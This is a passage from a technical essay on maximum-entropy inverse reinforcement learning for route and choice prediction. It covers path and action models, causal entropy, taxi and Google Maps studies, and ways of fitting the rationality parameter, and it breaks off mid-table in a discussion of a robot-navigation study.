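A simple example is a map with a start, a junction and a destination. One road runs directly from the start to the destination and has a reward of −2. Another runs from the start to the junction, and two separate roads run from the junction to the destination. These last three roads each have a reward of −1, so there are three routes from the start to the destination, each with a total reward of −2.

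The backward pass begins at the destination, which gets a weight of 1. The weight of any other place is a sum over the roads leading out of it, where each road contributes exp(−cost) times the weight of the place it leads to. The junction gets 2 × 0.368 = 0.736. The start gets 0.368 × 0.736 = 0.271 from the road to the junction and 0.135 from the direct road, for a total of 0.406. This total is the partition function, and adding up exp(−cost) over the three routes gives the same number. Dividing each road's contribution by the total for the place it leaves gives the probability that the driver takes it. At the start, that probability is 2/3 for the road to the junction and 1/3 for the direct road.

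The forward pass places a probability of 1 at the start and spreads it along the roads. The junction receives 2/3, and each of the three roads into the destination carries 1/3. Multiplying each road's expected use by its features and adding the results gives the expected features for the gradient.

If the driver never takes a street twice, its expected use is the probability that the driver will pass along it. Once the weights have settled, a navigation system could also use these probabilities to warn drivers about a traffic jam only if they are likely to reach it.

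Loops can make the partition function infinite even when every road has a cost, as Ziebart and colleagues point out. Suppose every junction offers two onward roads, each costing c. Making routes one road longer doubles the number of routes but multiplies the weight of each by exp(−c). The sum of the weights is finite only if 2 exp(−c) is below 1, which requires c to be above about 0.69. At lower costs, the number of routes grows faster than their weights shrink, so the sum is infinite.

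Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) found in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the published passes, in general, only approximate the expected visits that the gradient needs, and Ziebart confirmed this to them. They trace the problem to a shortcut for actions with random outcomes. Road maps don't usually have such actions. Most public code has the same flaw.

Their exact version keeps separate totals for paths of each length, which also lets the demonstrations differ in length. Its running time grows with the square of the longest demonstration's length. Padding the shorter demonstrations with a dummy state that adds no reward makes that growth linear. In their experiments, the exact gradients led to better estimates of the reward.

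### Choosing a route or choosing each turn

Earlier researchers had applied the softmax rule to sequences of decisions differently. In their *action model*, the driver makes a noisy choice at every junction, and the value of each turn is the total reward of the best route that begins with it. Ziebart and colleagues compare this with their own *path model* on three equally good routes, arranged like the ones on the map above.

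Under the path model, each route has a probability of one third. Under the action model, the direct road and the road to the junction both lead to a best total of −2, so each has a probability of 50%. A driver who reaches the junction is equally likely to take either road from there, so the three routes have probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%.

Both models amount to a softmax choice at each junction, but they assign different values to reaching the next one. In the action model the junction is worth −1, the reward of the best road onward. In the path model it is worth ln 0.736 = −0.31, which is −1 plus ln 2 for having two ways to continue. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) show in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* that when we multiply the path model's turn probabilities along a route, the values of the intermediate junctions cancel, leaving exp(total reward) divided by the partition function.

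Ziebart and colleagues make a good case against the action model. In that model, a route competes only with the alternatives at each junction, so a route with many forks loses probability at every one. As a result, the best route may not be the most probable. If the direct road cost 2.2 instead of 2, it would be the worst of the three routes, but the action model would still give it 45% and the other two 27% each. The path model would give it 29% and the other two about 35% each.

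The action model is also harder to fit. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues note in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* that its likelihood can have several peaks, and that a fitted action model is not guaranteed to earn the same reward as the driver.

But suppose the two roads beyond the junction are opposite sides of one small square. Most people would then count only two real alternatives, so 50/25/25 looks like the better forecast. The path model makes the red-bus mistake here. Economists interpret the additional ln 2 as the expected benefit of seeing both roads on arrival and taking whichever looks better that day, which makes sense if the roads have separate traffic but very little sense if they are two sides of a square.

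The action model doesn't really solve the overlap problem either, because it discounts the duplicate in only one direction. On the return journey, the driver faces all three roads at once, each with a best total of −2, so the model gives each route a probability of one third.

The action model's more dependable advantage is that it is easier to compute. It needs only the best route from each place, which standard shortest-path algorithms find quickly, and it cannot produce an infinite sum. Since neither model handles overlapping routes properly, the choice between them depends mostly on how well they predict.

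### The Pittsburgh taxi study

Ziebart and colleagues tested both on GPS data from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles of driving in 12 weeks. They matched the GPS readings to a map with more than 300,000 road segments and 900,000 possible turns, and split the readings into about 13,000 trips. They discarded about 30% of the trips as too short, too noisy or too full of loops. They used a fifth of the remaining trips for training and the other 7,403 for testing.

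The models represented each route with 22 features: the miles driven on each type of road, in each speed band and at each lane count, plus the number of turns of each kind. One set of weights covered all drivers and destinations. The models were given the start and end of each trip and had to predict the route between them.

| Model | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
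|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action model, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action model, lowest-cost route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Path model | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The path model came first on every measure, and Ziebart and colleagues report that the differences are statistically significant. But its lead in matching was small. It matched about one percentage point more of the distance than the best version of the action model, and on the stricter 90% test it got about 165 more trips right out of 7,403. Always predicting the fastest route already matched 72% of the distance.

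The gap in log probability looks more impressive, but there are two reasons to treat it with caution. A difference of 1.06 means that the path model typically gave the driver's actual route 2.9 times as much probability as the action model did, roughly 1 in 940 instead of 1 in 2,700. The paper describes these as probabilities of training routes in its text, but as probabilities of withheld routes in the caption of its results table. The researchers also fitted the path model over a limited set of reasonably good routes, to save time and avoid loops. If they scored it over the same set, its probability was spread over fewer routes than the action model's.

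One reason no model matched much more of the distance is that drivers choose different routes for the same trip. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* cites earlier research in which only 35% of 2,517 recorded routes were the fastest according to a commercial route planner. Ziebart and colleagues also asked 21 students to choose among seven routes for a familiar journey, under six conditions such as rush hour or fresh snow. No more than eight students chose the same route under any condition, and 15 changed their route depending on the conditions. A model that predicts a single route for such a group will be wrong about most of its members, but it can still accurately predict the probability of each route.

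The companion paper also added features to the path model for the time of day, the day of the week, accidents, congestion and closures, along with a separate adjustment for each road segment. It trained the model on 80% of the trips instead of 20%. The model then matched 82.6% of the distance, up from 78.79%, while the fastest route matched 72.5%. Because the features and the amount of training data changed together, we can't tell how much each contributed to the improvement.

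Adding information on time and traffic raised the model's accuracy at individual junctions from 91.0% to 93.2% over 55,725 turns. The best model based on counting what drivers had previously done at each junction got 86.2%. Counting works well on busy roads but not where there are few records. Whole routes predicted from such counts matched only about 62% of the distance, which is worse than assuming drivers took the fastest route.

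### Larger maps and richer rewards

Economists independently developed nearly the same model. In 2013, Fosgerau and colleagues introduced *recursive logit*, in which a traveller makes a softmax choice at each junction, taking into account the value of all the routes onward. Tran and colleagues show that on a road map this gives the same distribution over routes as the path model. In *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (2022), Zhao and Liang note that economists solve the backward pass as a set of linear equations, whereas Ziebart and colleagues repeat it until it converges. Zhao and Liang consider the repeated passes slower on large networks and the equations hard to combine with neural networks.

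Economists usually explain the randomness by saying that people respond to things the observer can't see, and this explanation also applies to whole routes. In *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Pitombeira-Neto, Santos and colleagues (2021) use it to model drivers in Fortaleza, Brazil, and prove that the path model is a special case of their own.

Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) describe the Google Maps model with 360 million parameters in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*. Their map has 200 million states. Training on the whole world took the equivalent of 1.4 years on a single graphics processor, even after they divided the map into regions and merged road segments that offered no choice of turn. They counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the traveller's entire route. Worldwide, the share of car routes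 predicted correctly rose from 42.8% with Google's hand-tuned costs to 49.6%, a relative improvement of 15.9%. For two-wheelers such as mopeds and scooters, they report a relative improvement of 24.1%.

Their study also compares the path and action models on far more data than the taxi study had. They ran the comparison in nine metropolitan areas, including Cairo, Manila and Nottingham. These are the results with their most detailed reward function:

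| Model | Car routes correct | Log loss | Two-wheeler routes correct | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned costs | 42.7% | – | 44.8% | – |
| Action model | 49.9% | 2.97 | 55.5% | 2.69 |
| Path model | 50.1% | 2.89 | 54.9% | 2.92 |
| Mixed model | 50.3% | 2.88 | 55.6% | 2.66 |

The path model does slightly better for cars and the action model for two-wheelers, so the path model lacks the clear lead it had in Pittsburgh. The path model was also harder to train. Its loss jumped when rewards came close to zero, a problem that the action model provably avoids.

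The mixed model considers all routes for a set number of steps and assumes the best route from there on. With one step it is the action model, and with unlimited steps it is the path model. Barnes and colleagues got their best results with ten steps, and training was 70% faster than for the path model. They suggest that people may weigh all the nearby options and only approximate the rest of the journey. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak, because the mixed model beats the next best by only a fraction of a percentage point, and they call that lead significant at a threshold of p < 0.122, much looser than the usual 0.05.

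The reward function mattered far more than the choice of model. With a simple weighted sum of features, the path model predicted 45.2% of car routes correctly. Replacing the sum with a neural network and a separate adjustment for every road raised this to 50.1%. That gain was more than 20 times the difference between the path and action models. A forecaster with limited time should probably spend it on the features.

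However, richer rewards are harder to interpret. On one road in Nottingham, the map wrongly marked the usual route as private because of a gate that is never closed. The fitted model gave the gated segment a large bonus, which improved the forecast by cancelling the map error but did not reflect a preference for driving past the gate. Tran and colleagues warn more generally that a flexible reward can absorb the effects of GPS errors, closed roads and congestion, which then look like preferences.

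Zhao and Liang avoid the backward pass by training one neural network to generate routes and another to tell the generated routes from real ones. They derive the reward from the second network. At first, some generated trips wandered for a long time or circled without arriving, because the reward did not depend on the destination. After they added the destination to the inputs, the method predicted Shanghai taxi routes better than standard economic models did, even for destinations absent from the training data. They tested it on a small part of the city with 712 road links.

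The most recent challenge, Kim, Kang and Sohn's *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (2026), again assumes that drivers are optimal. It trains a neural network to estimate how costly each road seems to a particular driver on a particular trip. The method draws a set of costs from the network's estimates, computes the lowest-cost route, and adjusts the network until that route resembles the one the driver took. Because the randomness is in the costs of individual roads, overlapping routes share it, so near-duplicates should gain much less probability than they do under softmax.

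Kim and colleagues tested this on 131,792 car trips in three districts of Seoul. The main score is the number of road links that the predicted and actual routes share, divided by the number that appear in either. The new model scored 0.666. Recursive logit scored 0.422 and an adversarial model like Zhao and Liang's scored 0.445, although they generated thirty routes from each of these and counted only the one closest to the actual route. Logit models that choose from a list of ten candidate routes, with a correction for overlap, scored up to 0.533. Their scores were averaged over all ten candidates, so any uncertainty in their predictions lowered the result.

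The size of the lead also depends on the measure. An alternative that predicts the flow of traffic on every road at once, and so also allows for overlap, scored only 0.489 on shared links. But it covered 90.1% of the distance drivers travelled, almost as much as the new model's 92.6%.

Personal information added little on the full set of test trips. The new model still scored 0.660 without the data on each driver's past speed and acceleration, but its score fell to 0.505 without a penalty that keeps the estimated costs close to measured travel times. Many sets of costs give the same route the lowest total cost, as they did for the optimal commuter, and the penalty selects a sensible set.

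Kim and colleagues built their model to reproduce routes and do not report log loss, so it is hard to judge how well it predicts probabilities. For each of three drivers making the same journey, they drew 100 sets of costs. These produced only one route for one driver, two for another and three for the third. Getting the same route from all 100 draws is close to the certainty that made the optimal model fail on the commuter's first morning.

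## Handling chance in the environment

On a road map, turning left at a given corner always leads to the same street. In other settings, the agent may not know where an action will lead until after taking it, as when a walker sets off for a bridge that may be shut. The path model handles these cases badly because it treats chance outcomes as something the agent can choose.

Suppose an agent can take a safe action that pays 1 or a gamble that pays 4 or −4 with equal chance. The gamble pays 0 on average, so we would expect most agents to play safe. The usual way to extend the path model to such choices is to weight each path by the probability of its chance events:

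P(path) is proportional to (probability of the outcomes along the path) × exp(reward).

At β = 1, the safe path has a weight of exp(1) = 2.72. The winning path has a weight of 0.5 × exp(4) = 27.30, and the losing path 0.5 × exp(−4) = 0.009. The model therefore predicts that the agent will gamble 91% of the time, which is the two gambling paths' share of the total weight. Applying the softmax rule to the average payoff of each action instead gives a gambling probability of exp(0) / (exp(0) + exp(1)), or 27%.

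The model gives the winning path a probability of 91% and the losing path 0.03%. This is wrong because the odds are even, so an agent who always gambled would win only half the time.

| Version of the gamble | Weighted paths | Softmax over average pay |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or −4, even odds, β = 1 | 91% | 27% |
| The same, with a 10% chance of winning | 67% | 1.5% |
| 4 or −100, even odds, β = 1 | 91% | almost 0% |
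| 4 or −4, even odds, β = 3 | 99.98% | 5% |

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) explain in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* that this model lets an agent ignore chance in exchange for a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the outcome's probability. For an even bet, the penalty is ln 2 = 0.69, which reduces the prize from 4 to 3.31, still far more than the reward for the safe action. The size of the possible loss hardly matters, so the forecast probability of betting stays at 91% even when the agent could lose 100. Raising β makes the forecast worse, which is a serious flaw in a parameter meant to measure rationality.

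The weighted formula began as an approximation. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues first supposed that chance had already settled the outcome of every action. They applied the path model to each possible set of outcomes and averaged the results. For the gamble, this predicts that the agent gambles 95% of the time when it would win and 0.7% when it would lose, or 48% overall. That forecast is reasonable if the agent can see the result before choosing. Because the average is generally too hard to compute, they assumed that randomness has "a limited effect on behavior" and that the partition function is the same for every set of outcomes. The approximation is poor for the gamble, where the partition function is 57.3 if the agent would win and 2.7 if it would lose.

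### Causal entropy

The solution is to count only the randomness in the agent's own choices, given what it knew when it made them. For a policy π, the *causal entropy* is

H = E[−Σ ln π(a_t | s_t)],

where the sum covers every step t and the expectation averages over both choices and chance. If the agent remembers earlier states and actions, π can depend on those too. It cannot depend on later states, which is what the word "causal" rules out, as *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) explains.

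The entropy of whole trajectories includes the randomness of the environment as well as that of the agent's choices. Suppose the agent gambles with probability p, and the gamble has two equally likely outcomes. The causal entropy is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2. The whole-trajectory entropy is larger by p ln 2 and is highest at p = 2/3, when all three paths are equally likely. Maximising whole-trajectory entropy would favour the gamble merely because its outcome is uncertain, a bias that Gleave and Toyer warn about.

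Snoswell and colleagues give a more rigorous defence of the weighted path formula. They show that, among all path distributions that match the demonstrated feature averages, the formula gives the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the weights that chance alone assigns to the paths. This is correct, but that distribution may change the odds of chance events. If we consider only distributions that keep the real odds, the divergence equals minus the causal entropy, so minimising it maximises causal entropy. The weighted path model and the maximum causal entropy model therefore differ only in whether the forecaster can alter the odds to match the data.

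This affects fitting as well as prediction. Suppose pay is the only feature, and an agent gambles 27% of the time, earning 0.73 on average. The weighted path model matches that average with a reward weight of 0.03, but it predicts that the agent gambles 49% of the time and wins 56% of those gambles. At the real odds, which are even, gambling that often would earn only 0.51. The model that maximises causal entropy keeps the odds even, so it can match the average only by predicting that the agent gambles 27% of the time, which requires a reward weight of 1.

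### The soft value recursion

In the maximum causal entropy problem, the forecaster chooses the policy with the highest causal entropy among those whose expected feature totals equal the averages in the demonstrations. The action probabilities in each state must sum to 1. The forecaster must know the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) and cannot change them.

As in the path model, each feature has a multiplier, which serves as its reward weight, so r(s, a) = θ·f(s, a). For given weights, the policy must maximise

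E[Σ (r(s_t, a_t) − ln π(a_t | s_t))].

We can solve this backwards from the last decision. Nothing comes after it, so the policy there maximises Σ π(a | s)(r(s, a) − ln π(a | s)). This is the single-choice problem with β = 1, and its solution is the softmax rule. Substituting that solution gives a maximum of ln Σ exp(r(s, a)), which we call V(s).

One decision earlier, action a earns r(s, a) immediately and V(s′) on average afterwards. Calling the total Q(s, a) turns this into the same single-choice problem, with Q in place of r. The solution at every step is therefore

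Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)),

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

This is the *soft value recursion*. At the last decision, Q equals r. With discounting, the expected next V is multiplied by γ. The logarithm of the sum of exponentials acts as a soft maximum, and replacing it with an ordinary maximum gives the standard algorithm for finding an optimal policy. The weighted path model has a similar recursion, but it averages exp(V) over the possible next states and then takes the logarithm, which overweights the best outcomes.

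Suppose again that the council closes the bridge on route B on half of all mornings, without notice. The routes are worth 4, 5 and 1 as before, but a commuter who finds the bridge closed can now follow the diversion, which is worth 0, or turn back and take A late, which is worth 2.

The recursion starts with the decision at the bridge. If the bridge is open, the commuter has only one option, so V = 5. If it is closed, V = ln(exp(0) + exp(2)) = 2.13, and the commuter turns back 88% of the time. The recursion then moves to the decision at the front door, where B has Q = 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 2.13 = 3.56, compared with 4 for A and 1 for C. The forecast is 59% for A, 38% for B and 3% for C. The weighted path model gives B 58% because it overweights the case where the bridge is open.

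Economists had this recursion in the 1980s. Rawat and Rust trace it to Rust's work, which modeled people as seeing a fresh set of Gumbel noise terms each time they choose. V then includes the benefit of choosing after seeing the noise, which adds 0.13 to V at the closed bridge, just as it added ln 2 at the junction with two equally good roads.

### Fitting the weights when luck affects the data

The forecaster fits the weights to the observed feature averages as before, using the soft value recursion as the backward pass. But in a small sample, those averages partly reflect luck. Suppose the record holds only two choices, both of them winning gambles. The average pay is 4, but no policy has an expected pay above 1. The fitted weight on pay therefore grows without limit, and the model predicts that the person will always play safe, even though they gambled both times.

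A sensible correction is to replace each actual outcome with its expected value given the action. The two gambles then count as 0 each, and the fitted weight becomes negative, as it should for someone who twice chose the action with the lower average payoff. Regularisation is still needed to keep the weight finite. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues suggested removing this kind of luck from the averages.

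Modelling chance correctly does not solve the problem of overlapping routes. Mai, Chan and Jaillet (2019), in *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, address this problem by letting the amount of randomness vary between states. On the earlier map with three equally good routes, if choices at the junction have μ times the usual noise, the direct road's probability is 1/(1 + 2^μ), the same formula as for nested buses. Mai and colleagues report that this improved predictions on taxi trips and a grid world, but the forecaster has to estimate more parameters.

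### The worst-case guarantee

The maximum-entropy forecast has the lowest expected log loss when an adversary picks the true behaviour from all those that match the feature averages. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, trace this result back at least to Topsøe in 1979. In 2010, Ziebart and colleagues used causal entropy to extend it to sequences of actions.

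The proof has two steps. The first shows that the adversary cannot affect the expected loss of the maximum-entropy policy. The log loss on one action is V(s) − Q(s, a), which equals V(s) − r(s, a) minus the expected next V. When we add these up over a trajectory and take the average, every V after the first cancels. What remains is

expected log loss = V(first state) − expected total reward.

The expected total reward is the weights times the feature averages, and the constraints fix those averages.

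The second step shows that any other forecast has a higher worst-case loss. The adversary can choose the maximum-entropy policy as the true behaviour. Expected log loss is lowest when the forecast equals the true probabilities, so any other forecast does worse against this behaviour than the maximum-entropy forecast does.

In the bridge example, V at the front door is 4.53 and the predicted commuter earns 3.68 on average, so the forecast's expected loss is 0.85 a day. Another commuter might never try B, taking A on 89% of mornings and C on the rest. This commuter also earns 3.68 on average, so the expected loss is again 0.85.

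A forecast can have a low worst-case loss and still be poor. The guarantee held even for the left-turn model that gave each route a probability of one third after four mornings of A, which is no better than a guess made without data. The guarantee requires the right feature averages and the right odds for the bridge. If the council repairs the bridge, the old averages may no longer hold and the guarantee lapses, although the fitted reward may still predict well.

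Preparing for an adversary can also be too cautious, since few commuters are trying to confuse a forecaster. A forecaster who knows that people rarely take C should add that as a constraint. Grünwald and Dawid say they neither advocate nor criticise maximum entropy, and caution that it can conflict with Bayesian updating. Their result for Shannon entropy applies to log loss. Other ways of scoring forecasts have their own versions of entropy and may favour different forecasts.

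### Choosing between the two models

If each action has only one possible outcome, the causal model and the path model give identical predictions, and the path model's formula is simpler. If chance matters and the agent learns the outcome only after acting, the causal model is better. But if the radio announces closures before the commuter leaves home, the forecaster should treat the bridge's condition as part of the state, not as chance.

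When the amount of chance is small, the path model overvalues an action by about half the variance of V across its possible next states. If the standard deviation is 0.3, this raises the odds of choosing the action by less than 5%, which most forecasters can ignore. In the bridge example, by contrast, the path model more than doubles the odds of B.

In 2010, Ziebart and colleagues compared the causal model with the weighted path model on three simulated agents that chased or avoided one another on a four-by-four grid. Each agent's moves succeeded with a fixed probability between 20% and 100%. In each of six settings, they trained the models on five trajectories of 40 steps and tested them on another. The causal model consistently predicted the agents' actions better. But the simulated agents planned using the correct odds, as the causal model assumes, so the test does not measure how well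 people plan with those odds.

The weighted formula is still in use. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives it for environments with random outcomes. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) assumes that demonstrators maximise expected reward plus entropy, but then uses the weighted formula for their trajectories. The assumption and the formula generally agree only when outcomes are certain. Gleave and Toyer also note that guided cost learning, a popular method for environments too complex to write down, assumes that outcomes are certain.

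Some people enjoy gambling, and 91% might be a good forecast for them. But the weighted formula would be right only by accident, because it makes every agent risk-seeking, to a degree that depends on β. It is better to use the causal model and include the appeal of gambling in the reward, so that we can infer from the data whether a particular person enjoys it.

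## Setting the rationality parameter

The examples so far have set β to 1 or 3 for illustration, or absorbed it into the fitted reward weights. To predict a real agent, the forecaster must fix β by hand, fit one value to past choices, fit separate values for different people or situations, or keep a probability distribution over β and update it as the agent acts.

### Fixing β by hand

Many researchers set β to 1, often by leaving it out of the formula, as Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. Setting β to 1 means assuming that people are about 2.7 times as likely to choose one option as another worth one unit less, whatever the unit is.

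Guessing too high is riskier than guessing too low. Suppose the commuter, whose routes A, B and C are worth 4, 5 and 1, really does follow the softmax rule with β = 1. The forecaster's expected log loss per morning depends on the assumed β as follows:

| Assumed β | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected log loss | 1.10 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 1.29 |

Setting the rationality parameter four times too low adds 0.20 to the loss, and setting it four times too high adds 0.65. The loss from an underestimate never exceeds 1.10, which is the loss from treating the routes as equally likely, but the loss from an overestimate has no upper limit. A forecaster who has to guess the parameter should therefore guess low.

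### Fitting one value

A forecaster who knows the rewards and has a record of choices usually picks the β that makes the record most probable. Suppose someone picks the better of two options 8 times in 10. If the better option is worth d more, the softmax rule gives it a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−βd)). Setting this to 0.8 gives exp(βd) = 4, so βd = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. The fitted β is therefore about 1.39 if d = 1 and 0.69 if d = 2.

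Both answers give the same forecast for this pair of options, so observing more choices between the two can't separate β from the gap, but adding a payment of known size can. Suppose the person is offered 1 unit for taking the worse option. If the gap was 1, the options are now equally good and the person should pick each half the time. If the gap was 2, the better option is still ahead by 1, and with β = 0.69 the person should pick it 67% of the time. The choice model in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) has this structure, since it multiplies payments by β alone and everything else by both β and an unknown weight.

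Ten choices determine β only roughly. With a gap of 1, the estimate would have been 0.85 after 7 good choices and 2.20 after 9. After 10 it would have been infinite, which gives the optimal model again, with its infinite loss at the agent's first mistake. *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (2026) fitted β to a language model's choices, repeating each decision 20 times at three settings of temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. At temperature 0 the choices were deterministic and the fitted β was infinite. A penalty on large values of β keeps the estimate finite, as it did for the bakery's weight.

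For the commuter who takes A four days running, the most probable β is 0.27, the same value found earlier for walks worth 4 on average. This β gives A a probability of 36%, B 48% and C 16%. The total log loss over the four mornings is 4.05, only slightly better than the 4.39 from treating the routes as equally likely.

Lowering β towards zero widens the forecast, but no value of β makes A the favourite. Softmax keeps the order of the assumed values when β is positive, which favours B, and reverses it when β is negative, which favours C. At β = 0 the three options tie. If the commuter chose A on 400 mornings in a row, the fitted β would still be 0.27, even though the commuter would be highly predictable. The low β reflects a poor match between the assumed values and the behaviour, not erratic choices. Predicting A requires different values or a model in which mistakes can repeat.

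### Inferring rewards with the wrong β

The forecaster often doesn't know the rewards and needs β to interpret the choices. Suppose the commuter's values could be either 4, 5 and 1 or 5, 4 and 1, and the forecaster considers these equally likely. The first set is correct, but one morning the commuter takes A by mistake. The odds in favour of the wrong set are then exp(β) to 1, which gives that set a probability of 57% at β = 0.27, 73% at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3. After four such mornings, the odds are 3 to 1 at β = 0.27 and about 163,000 to 1 at β = 3.

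Ghosal and colleagues prove more generally that when a person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the person never makes a mistake, the true reward stays among the best-fitting ones at any β, and a low β only makes the forecaster slower to become confident.

They tested this in grid worlds with 1,000 candidate rewards. Simulated people gave demonstrations, chose between pairs of trajectories, or stopped a robot partway along its path. To calibrate β, the researchers gave each simulated person four known rewards to pursue and fitted β to five responses per reward. They then used five more responses to infer an unknown reward and measured regret, the reward lost by acting on the inferred reward instead of the true one. When the simulated people were very noisy, the fitted β led to significantly less regret than the default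 of 1 and nearly matched the results with the true β. Overestimating β was more harmful than underestimating it.

The researchers also simulated people with systematic biases. Myopic people undervalued later rewards, people with an "extremal" bias paid too much attention to the most intense moments, and optimistic people overrated the chance of good outcomes. Fitting β reduced regret for the first two biases but not for optimism, and it often did much worse than using a model of the exact bias. For optimistic people, the best-fitting β varied from one reward to another, so a β fitted on one task was a poor guide to the next. Fitting β can therefore compensate for some biases, but it is hard to know in advance which ones.

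A study with seven real users gave similar results. Fitting β helped with demonstrations, which users gave through slippery controls. It made little difference to comparisons, which people answered almost optimally. It helped most when the algorithm chose which kind of feedback to request, since a badly wrong β leads it to request the less informative kind. In the simulations, comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when people were very noisy, and less informative when they were highly rational. Seven users is a very small sample, and the calibration depends on people pursuing an assigned goal as they would pursue their own. The researchers acknowledge that calibration may be difficult in some settings.

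Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues found a similar asymmetry with a newer method in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They simulated experts at four levels of β, from random to optimal, and interpreted each expert's behaviour using all four values. With few demonstrations, underestimating the expert's rationality worked best. They also note that most current methods for inferring a probability distribution over rewards need the designer to supply β. In their main experiments, they supplied the exact value that had generated the data, which nobody can do for real people.

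A theorem in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) seems to imply the opposite, that a wrong β does not affect how the inferred reward ranks policies. Suppose a forecaster sees the commuter's exact choice probabilities at β = 1 but assumes β = 2. The forecaster then infers a gap of 0.5 instead of 1 between B and A, and a gap of 2 instead of 4 between B and C. Every gap is halved, and multiplying all rewards by a positive number leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, as Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*.

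The theorem doesn't contradict the experiments, because it assumes that the forecaster observes the entire policy, which in practice would take unlimited data. With five responses, a few mistakes can dominate the record. A forecaster choosing from a fixed list of candidate rewards may also be unable to rescale them to make up for the wrong β.

### A separate β for each person, state or answer

People are more reliable in some situations than in others, which suggests using more than one β, but each value is then estimated from less data. *Quantifying Human Rationality in Ad-hoc Teamwork* (Hanina, Mirsky and colleagues, 2022) estimated a separate β for every state of a game in which a person walks across a grid to a workstation while a robot fetches the right tool. In 720 runs, 45 participants visited 399 of the 870 states. They almost always moved optimally in about 60% of the visited states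 and almost never did in about 10%. But most of the states in the second group had a single visitor who made one bad move.

Their formula makes this worse. It converts the share of optimal moves in a state into a rationality parameter without accounting for how bad the suboptimal moves were. With natural logarithms and the constant they chose, a state with one visit gets a value of 0 if the move was suboptimal and about 100,000 if it was optimal. Someone choosing at random between two moves, one of them optimal, would get about 1.36, when the correct value is 0. The researchers suggest blending values across neighbouring states, which would help with the sparse data, as would pulling each estimate towards a shared average.

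Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) went further in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* and gave each annotator's choice its own β. They worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models using people's choices between pairs of responses. A second language model judged how likely each choice was to reflect a cognitive bias, such as ignoring sample size, and the method lowered β for choices that seemed likely to be biased. In the training data, simulated annotators preferred the biased response three times as often as the correct one. The resulting model answered correctly 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training and about 1.8% after training with any fixed β.

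The fixed values failed for the same reason that no β could make route A the favourite. If most annotators prefer the biased response, the best-fitting reward ranks it higher, and lowering β only widens the gap in reward between the two responses. The improvement came from the judge's outside knowledge. The gain over the fixed-β baseline exceeded 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, but was at most one point for the four types where its accuracy was below 55%. The method aims to recover what people would prefer without the bias, so a model meant to predict what the annotators will actually choose next should leave the bias in.

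In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robot sets a separate β for each feature of each question it asks. A value of 0 means the robot assumes the person ignores that feature when answering. A single answer cannot determine this many parameters, so their values have to come mostly from the designer's assumptions.

### Lowering β after a surprise

A forecaster who watches the agent continuously can assign a probability to each of several values of β and update these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every action. Suppose the forecaster first considers β = 0, 1 and 3 equally likely for the commuter. After the commuter chooses A on four mornings, the probabilities of these values are 71%, 29% and 0.03%. Averaging the three forecasts with these weights gives a 31% chance of A, 44% of B and 24% of C.

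In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) used this idea to keep a small flying robot away from a pedestrian. They treated β as the robot's confidence in its model of the person. A low β does not necessarily mean that the person is irrational, because a person who swerves may have a good reason that the robot cannot detect.

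A simplified version shows how one surprise changes the robot's path. A pedestrian can step one metre forward, back, left or right, and the goal is far ahead. A step sideways wastes about 1 metre of walking and a step back wastes 2. At β = 10 the probability of a step to the left is 0.005%, and at β = 0.05 it is 25%. If the robot assigns 99% probability to β = 10 and 1% to β = 0.05, it predicts a step to the left with probability 0.25%. Fisac and colleagues let their robot accept a collision probability of up to 1%, so it could fly through the space on the pedestrian's left. If the pedestrian then steps left, the probability that β is 0.05 jumps from 1% to 98%, the chance of another step left rises to about 25%, and the robot has to keep clear.

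Confidence also has to recover once the person becomes predictable again, which can be slow with plain Bayesian updating. If the commuter switches to B after four mornings of A, β = 3 takes 25 mornings to become more probable than β = 1. Fisac and colleagues therefore move the probabilities slightly towards equality between observations, so that old evidence gradually counts for less. If the commuter's forecaster moves them 10% of the way each morning, the same change takes six mornings.

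To test the method, they recorded 48 walks by 16 people and simulated the robot flying among the recordings. They compared an adaptive β with fixed values of 0.05 and 10 in three situations:

| Situation | Distance kept from the person | Robot's travel time |
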